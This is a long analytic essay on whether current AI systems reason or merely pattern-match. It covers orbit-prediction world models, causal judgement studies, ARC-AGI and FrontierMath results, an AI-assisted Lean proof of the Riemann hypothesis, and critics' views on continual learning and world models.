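Even a model that predicts almost perfectly may not have learned why things happen. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and answered questions that Kepler's geometry could not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

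They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then gave it a little further training on a different task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn this. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

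Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. As a check, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

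The odd formulas show that the network's predictions of force followed no single law, even though its predictions of position were excellent. A search of this kind returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the network need not have contained five laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb.

Networks trained on records of Othello games chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is understandable, because they were trained only to predict the next move. They had still learned a good deal about the board. A transformer trained on games correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not first been trained on games.

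These were small networks trained only on orbits or game records. An LLM has been trained on many statements of Newton's law and can state it. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet at 450 moments, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. Masses don't change within one solar system, so a model only had to find that the values fell with the square of the distance. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five systems. The result shows that a model can fail to recognise where a law applies, which is a weaker finding than the one about the orbit network.

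The orbit result depends partly on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the data were fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only a blurred map of space, which made it hard to work out a distance, let alone a force.

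They trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two positions are enough in principle, because for a short interval $\Delta t$ Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

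where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at time $t$ and $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions needs something equivalent to that last term. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and extend it.

Probes of the network's activity showed this difference. With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they recovered the shape more accurately than the force.

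The failure to find Newton's law is therefore not inherent in transformers. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the law and chose the two-position window because of it. Minimising prediction error alone would not have led to Newton's law, since networks with the longer window predicted better. Their problem was also easier because every sun had the same mass. In the original study the mass varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to determine it. Liu and colleagues also showed that the force was present inside the network, but did not show that the network could use it for a new task, which the original study had tested.

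Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good world model, an internal representation of how things work that can predict the results of actions. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, thinks AI needs such a model. More scale may not help much. In a simplified test with tokens, Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the network's internal representations soon stopped improving its map of space, while using fewer bins improved it greatly. That fits premise 3, but the fix was a modest design change.

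### People and everyday judgement

The comparison with people assumes that people do much better than models. Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested this assumption with short stories about everyday cause and effect. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In others, the solver has to identify what caused an outcome, or where something is after a person turns round. The study used 433 of these items, each with two possible answers, and tested 46 language models and 142 people, who answered 55 items each.

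The people were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87. Many of the weaker models did badly on the same items as the people did. Google's gemma-4-12b matched the people most closely in this respect, but it was right only 61 per cent of the time.

Both people and models were sensitive to details that should make no difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. Carelessness can't explain all of these errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw an item again, and some wrote justifications for them.

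But some of these may not have been mistakes. As with the small kiwis in the arithmetic problem, a reader may reasonably assume that the stove matters, and that Ali moved the pot onto it. The researchers admit that their items are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely answer. The 71 per cent figure therefore partly measures how often people read a story as the researchers did, and doesn't safely show that GPT-5.2 understands such situations better than people do.

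Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. They call the parts they altered neurons, but these were attention heads, larger components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They proceeded in two stages:

1. They sorted the heads by activation patching. For the story "The painting is North of Ali", they replaced a head's activity with its activity on "The painting is South of Ali", which changes the answer, and then with its activity on "The mountain is North of Ali", which shouldn't. A head that affected the answer more in the first case counted as sensitive to abstract structure, and one that affected it more in the second counted as sensitive to content.
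2. They switched off growing numbers of one kind of head by setting their output to zero, and measured how closely the model's preferences still followed human accuracy.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the resemblance to people, while switching off the abstract heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The main analysis used gemma-4-12b, and the pattern held when the researchers combined results from 15 models.

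The researchers infer that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal judgement. The behavioural results make this plausible, but the experiment on attention heads is weaker evidence than it might seem. People's accuracy depended on the objects in the story, so a model that loses track of the objects will resemble them less. The researchers also could not perform the same experiment on the participants. The models that did best were less like people, and the researchers could not examine their internal workings, so the suggestion that these models are no more abstract than the others is a guess.

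The result doesn't extend to mathematics or science either. An everyday story calls for a quick judgement about a familiar situation, where details such as stew or coffee usually carry useful information, but such details must make no difference to the chain of steps in a proof. Studdiford and Lupyan make this distinction themselves, writing that people often depend on diagrams and learned pen-and-paper methods for logic and arithmetic.

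A sceptic can reply that although people may jump to conclusions about stew, they can also stop, check an answer against a rule and correct it, and that skilled work needs this ability. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that people can step back in this way.

The reply is right about people, but anyone who makes it has given up the assumption that pattern matching excludes reasoning. If people judge everyday situations largely by resemblance and can also check their judgments against rules, one system can do both. The sceptic has to show that models can't check their judgments this way, and evidence of pattern matching doesn't show that.

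The human ability is also less reliable than the reply suggests. The participants who justified their wrong answers had a second chance to notice their mistakes but missed them. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an earlier experiment in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often classified 798 as odd.

A chain of thought could give a model something like pen and paper, since the model can write down a result and return to it later. DeepSeek-R1, which works this way, beat the participants by 19 points, although the study did not test whether the written steps were the reason. The Tower of Hanoi failures are evidence on the other side. How reliably models follow and check rules is still disputed, and stories about stew can't settle it because they hardly require a model to do either. New problems with many steps that depend on one another are a much better test.

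## Analytic reasoning on new problems

Premise 1 would be in serious trouble if AI systems could solve problems unlike anything in their training data, through many steps that depend on one another. But some problems are newer than others, and they demand different things of the solver:

- The designer of a new puzzle knows the solution, and the solver has to find it.
- An open conjecture in mathematics asks a precise question, but nobody knows the answer.
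- A researcher looking for a fruitful line of work has to supply the question as well.
- Someone who invents a theory may also have to invent the concepts needed to state it.

During 2026, AI systems mastered puzzles that none of them could solve in the spring, and helped prove open conjectures. There is much less evidence about whether they can pose questions and invent theories.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

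François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the best-known puzzles of this kind, defines intelligence by how a system learns. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises his view, it is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks for which it had no preparation. The idea has roughly the shape of a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill gained at unfamiliar tasks}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

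Suppose two people learn a new card game equally well in ten rounds, but one has spent years playing similar games. They are equally skilled at the new game, but the one without that practice is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply the definition. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to have its own rule and to require only basic concepts that every adult has, so stored facts help little. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

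*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20 per cent on this first version until 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then made a second version that combined rules in more complex ways. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

These scores are weaker evidence of general reasoning than they look. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, warns that developers can overfit even carefully made static puzzles by producing training data aimed at them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the second version's public leaderboard. A network that small is unlikely to have a broad ability to reason, which suggests that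 preparation for this type of puzzle can by itself raise scores a good deal.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person completes a level in $h$ actions and a system takes $a$, the system's score for the level is

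$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human action count, $h$, came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and ARC Prize planned to stop a system at five times that count. Under that limit, any completed level earns at least 4 per cent. The best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent overall, or 0.50 per cent in the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, so it must have completed very few levels.

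Human performance on the games is less clear than the publicity suggests. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. This lower figure is less surprising given the scoring formula, under which someone who finishes every level but takes 44 per cent more actions than the reference player scores 48 per cent.

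AI scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal. The two columns of scores differ in the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.37%, later revised to 0.50% | – |
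| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 per cent of levels, GPT-6 Astra with its provider's memory features used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten people, but beating it still puts Astra ahead of most people who finished.

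In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. One line, for example, recorded that one mechanism should extend to length 3 and another retract to length 2. In a separate trial that allowed it to write programs, Astra built a model of a maze game with guards and moving patrols, and wrote a program that compared the model's predictions with what then happened on the screen. Astra was using a world model for its intended purpose and checking its own judgement against a rule. Sceptics who contrast people with pattern matchers have to say that AI models can't do this kind of checking.

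### One model with two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from the same model on the same games. About five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and published the likely reason for the gap in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

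OpenAI's own settings keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material when space runs out. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

Astra's results also suggest that memory matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. Within the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

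OpenAI's harness can't have supplied the solutions, because its memory features are general and contain nothing about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

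The lower score on the standard harness still suggests that Astra was bad at selecting the information it would need later. The harness gave it all the information needed to solve each game and let it keep any notes it wrote. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions, and no model in the December results had done so.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which exaggerates the advance because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the record rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still a very large gain.

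### Practice on similar games

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game but not the practice it had beforehand, although under Chollet's definition a system that practiced more gets less credit for the same skill. A company could therefore raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar games.

There are signs that something similar happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

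Opus 5 had not yet moved, so it can't have discovered the rules by experiment and must have recognised the type of game. The two games together work like a perturbation test, and the result looks like template filling. Ning says the pattern fits training on games of the same type, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used, and the comparison covers very few games.

People have prior experience too, and most adults have played games before, but they have far less experience than Astra. Joscha Bach, a researcher quoted by Musser, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet. If all training counts as experience, Astra may score badly on Chollet's ratio even though it beats people at the test he designed to measure that ratio.

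The objection matters less for automation. An employer who wants a machine to handle unfamiliar cases doesn't care how much text it was trained on. The objection would matter if the ability disappeared on cases unlike the training data, and the result on Ning's less familiar game suggests it sometimes does.

### Mathematics with known and unknown answers

FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The hardest are in Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

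The two figures come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain only a little of the rise. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was unusable, a model that solved 5 per cent of the full set solved at most about 9 per cent of the sound problems.

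During 2026, AI companies began to claim proofs of open conjectures, which, unlike FrontierMath problems, have no answer known in advance. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering a network with loops. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

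The most striking case came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every $s$ at which the function equals zero has real part $\tfrac12$. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Only a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

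Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

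The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. A program can confirm that such a proof establishes its stated theorem, but people have to check that this is the right statement and that nobody has added an extra assumption. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement, using several independent checkers (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

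According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the statement is identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. That listing is little evidence of whether the proof is correct, because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

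The proof was new, so Claude could not have recalled it. A person chose the general approach, which already existed, so Claude had a good deal of guidance. Our knowledge of how much Claude contributed also depends on the word of an Anthropic employee, who made his announcement the day after the company's stock market debut. But even if Claude did much less than he says, a valid argument of this length needed a great many steps that no earlier text contained. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems never reason.

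### What a checker contributes

A sceptic can still object that mathematics and games are special because somebody can check the results. The objection has real force. In the Tower of Hanoi, small errors cut the chance of completing $m$ steps to $q^m$, where $q$ is the chance of getting each one right. Now suppose that a checker rejects every wrong step and the solver may try each step up to $k$ times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finishing becomes

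$$\left(1-(1-q)^k\right)^m$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $m = 1{,}000$, a solver has practically no chance without a checker, but succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time with a checker and 20 attempts at each step. A system can therefore produce a long, correct proof even if half the steps it tries are wrong.

But a checker can't supply the right step. If the solver never produces it, $q$ is zero and no number of attempts will help. So a formal proof is good evidence that a system can find the ideas it needs, but poor evidence that it would be reliable in work where nobody catches its mistakes.

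ARC Prize similarly concedes that the games in ARC-AGI-3, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Models also don't always score highly on tasks whose results can be checked. ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical software work, and 64.6 per cent on a version for scientific research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. Percentages on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but these results are a reason not to infer from the puzzle scores that Astra can do ordinary work equally well.

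Benchmarks do favour checkable problems, as critics say, and this limits what the results show. But it doesn't fully account for the results, because a problem can have a checkable answer and still require a great deal of reasoning, as the Riemann hypothesis did for 167 years.

### Posing questions and inventing theories

Demis Hassabis has long held that AGI must do more than solve conjectures. In an interview summarised in heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says it should also be able to come up with groundbreaking ones, as a new Einstein would. One of his examples is to give a system only the physics known in 1901 and see whether it arrives at relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Another is to have it invent a game as good as Go, whereas existing systems have only found good moves in it.

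The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet this demand, since Riemann posed the question and Alpöge supplied the approach. But solving a problem can involve posing others. A long proof needs many intermediate statements, and somebody has to guess which are worth proving. If Claude did a large part of that, it was already posing questions, though small ones whose value became clear as soon as they helped the proof.

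The value of larger questions takes much longer to establish. The Riemann hypothesis became central partly because mathematicians later showed how many other results would follow from it. Developers can't easily train a model on a reward that arrives decades later, so reinforcement learning may help least with posing such questions. The delay also makes this ability hard to test, which partly explains the lack of evidence for it.

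The relativity test avoids this difficulty, because physicists already know which theory the system should find. But it would be awkward to run, because the system could learn only from texts written before the cut-off. There are far fewer of these than current models use, and a single stray document about later physics could spoil the result. The system might fail only because it had too little to read. Almost every physicist alive in 1901 also failed to find relativity, so failure wouldn't show whether a machine lacks some human ability or is merely as good as an ordinary professional. The Go test has no known answer to check against, since people would have to play a new game for a long time to find out how deep it was.

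Informal evidence favours the sceptics. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's impression from the first weeks after the model's release. ARC Prize is working on a fourth version of its test, planned for early 2027, which Faisal says will require systems to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

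### Whether sceptics keep moving the standard

A fourth version is open to the complaint that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, such as the programs that won at chess and Go. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the designers of ARC-AGI keep substantial control over its tasks and revisions, so they can always make another test that current systems fail.

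Replacing a test can be reasonable. Chess programs could play superbly but do nothing else, so people rightly concluded that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Replacing a test is suspicious only if the sceptic admits no mistake when a machine passes the old one.

ARC Prize has handled this fairly well. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. It had also expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve, but after Astra's result it acknowledged that frontier models generally don't. Sceptics who cited the absence of any new scientific result from an LLM should make a similar concession.

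Enthusiasts also adjust the standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. AGI can exist under this loose definition while most skilled work still needs people.

For the argument about automation, whether premises 1 and 2 use the same standard matters more than who has moved it. If analytic reasoning means working out new problems from their structure, much skilled work plausibly needs it, but the best systems of late 2026 have shown it in games and mathematics. If it means posing the questions that open up a field, or inventing relativity, no system has clearly shown it. But very few engineers, lawyers or even scientists do that in their jobs, so premise 2 would be false of most skilled work.

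A sceptic can still make a narrower claim, that AI systems reason well only where something checks their steps, and that much skilled work has no such check. The results from games and mathematics are compatible with this claim. To support it, a sceptic would need to show that the same systems fail at unfamiliar problems in ordinary work, and that the failures persist as the systems improve.

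## Abilities said to need new ideas

Premise 3 implies that some failures will persist however much computing power developers add, because present methods can't produce the abilities that would prevent them. Many AI researchers shared this view when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

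The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 per cent may be based on far fewer than 475 people. Even with 150 answers the standard error would be only 3.5 points, so chance can't explain so large a majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

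Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a verdict on LLMs, but the question covered every current approach. The answers are also old by the field's standards, since the panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. In the same survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning that they work by explicit rules and logic. The models that have since done well in mathematics reason mainly in written text, although symbolic programs such as Lean often check the result.

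Critics most often name continual learning, learning from few examples, world models, long-range planning and reliability as the missing abilities. The evidence differs a good deal from one ability to the next.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning on the job, as a new employee does every day. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so anything it works out in one conversation is unavailable in the next unless other software saves it.

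Developers could let the parameters go on changing, but training on new material alone can erase what a network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, which a network with only two parameters is enough to show. Let its output be

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. It correctly gives 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Now it has to learn that the input $(1, 0)$ should give 3. Training changes only $w_1$, because $w_2$ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the answer. When $w_1$ reaches 3 the new answer is right, but the old input $(1, 1)$ now gives 4. The values $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would get both right, and training on the two examples together would find them.

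The standard way to reduce forgetting is to mix old training data with the new, so each update requires a sizeable training run. Other methods protect the parameters that matter most for old tasks, or add a few new parameters and freeze the rest. These methods reduce forgetting but limit how much the network can learn.

In practice, developers mostly work around the problem. One way is to give the model a long context, which is the text it can take in at once. Some models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. If an employee reads and hears 50,000 words in a working day, that is three working weeks' worth. The model can use all of this text without changing its parameters, but once the context is full, some text must be removed to make room for more. Long contexts also take a lot of computation, because each token in a standard transformer draws on every earlier one. Doubling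 the text roughly quadruples this part of the computation.

Stored notes last longer than a model's context. The model writes down what may be useful, and software puts the relevant notes back into its context later. Better memory of this general kind helped GPT-5.6 Sol nearly triple its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Notes work well for facts that fit into a sentence, such as a client's preferences, but they help much less with skills that people learn by practice and can't fully describe.

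Frequent retraining does change the parameters. A developer that releases a new version every few months can train it on recent events and on examples of tasks the last version failed. But the model learns from these months late, and the developer can't simply train it on a firm's confidential way of handling its accounts when the firm's competitors use the same model.

Demis Hassabis doesn't regard these substitutes as a solution. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he said that an assistant should ideally change its underlying model over time, not just keep a user's data in the context, and that nobody had worked out how to do this yet. He took some encouragement from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, but said it was not yet clear whether such techniques would work in the messier real world.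 Games are easier to learn from because a program can play as many rounds as it needs and always finds out who won.

The substitutes improved during 2025 and 2026, but the problem itself was still unsolved when Hassabis spoke in January 2026. How much that matters depends on how much lasting memory a job requires. A contractor who gets a full written brief needs little, far less than an accountant whose value comes from ten years with the same client.

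### Learning from few examples

People often learn from very little. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to LLMs, gave driving as an example at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no car can drive itself under all conditions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

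The comparison with a teenager learning to drive leaves out most of what the teenager has already learned in some sixteen years of watching things move and judging distances. LLMs also get general experience before specific practice. Once trained, they can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The early ARC puzzles test this ability directly, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, so in this sense the gap between LLMs and people has narrowed a great deal.

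The general training of a large LLM still takes trillions of words, while a child hears well under 100 million by the early teens. One reason LLMs need so much text is that each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so a network usually has to train on a fact many times before it can use it reliably.

Present AI methods train large circuits through which information flows once, in one direction. Stuart Russell told Live Science that such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, which makes them "a glorified lookup table" that needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. His evidence is that ordinary players can beat Go programs that were supposed to be superhuman. He may have in mind tasks such as tracing a chain of connected stones. A person does this by repeating one short rule, moving to the next adjoining stone, while a circuit without loops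 needs extra parts for each extra stone.

This is a good argument against a network that answers in a single pass. A reasoning model can repeat a rule by writing out each application of it, which is why Merrill and Sabharwal could prove that written steps extend what a transformer can compute. But being able to write out steps doesn't by itself reduce the amount of text a model needs in the first stage of training, so Russell may still be right about why it needs so much.

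Once a model has learned English, programming and some law from trillions of words, it can apply them to millions of different tasks, so developers don't have to repeat the training for each one. This works while there is enough data, and Live Science cites projections that developers will run out of human-written text by the end of the decade. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there was some truth in the worry, but that existing methods and data could still yield a good deal more.

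Collecting training data once isn't enough when experience with one task doesn't transfer to another. This is mainly a problem for robots. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, an account of an interview with LeCun, describes how vision-language-action models, which extend LLMs to physical movement, often need new demonstrations for each new task, object or setting. The cost of data therefore rises at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Office work may have a milder version of the problem where there are few written records of how a firm does things.

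### World models and LeCun's argument

LeCun thinks the main thing LLMs lack is a world model. He said in Seoul that understanding language had turned out to be easy, but understanding the real world had not. He contrasted AI's ability to prove theorems and pass professional exams with robots' struggle to do household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*).

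He has often supported this view by comparing what a child sees with what an LLM reads. In a post on X in March 2024, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, each carrying 10 bytes per second. The child has then received

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

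through the eyes. An LLM trained on $10^{13}$ tokens of 2 bytes each has received $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so the child has had nearly 58 times as much. LeCun rounded this to 50.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumed rate of 10 bytes per second per fibre. In later lectures LeCun put the rate at about 1 byte and compared the child with a larger LLM, trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each. The totals are then nearly equal, at $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes for the child and $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ for the LLM. These figures support a weaker but still interesting claim, that four years of looking around supply about as much raw data as the largest collections of text.

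The amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since much of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still grow up to reason and do skilled work, so it can't be essential, though touching and moving things might be. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that LLMs need too many examples, because if a four-year-old has taken in as much data as an LLM, the child hasn't learned from only a little data.

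LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An LLM predicts the next token, and a system trained to generate video has to produce every pixel. LeCun objects that much of any scene is unpredictable. In his example, as 鉅亨網 recounts it, someone who pushes an open bottle full of water knows it may fall over but can't predict which way it will fall or how the light will move across it. A JEPA system predicts a summary of what happens next and leaves out such details.

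In symbols, an encoder $E$ turns an observation $x_t$, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers. A predictor $P$ takes those numbers and an action $a_t$, and training lowers

$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

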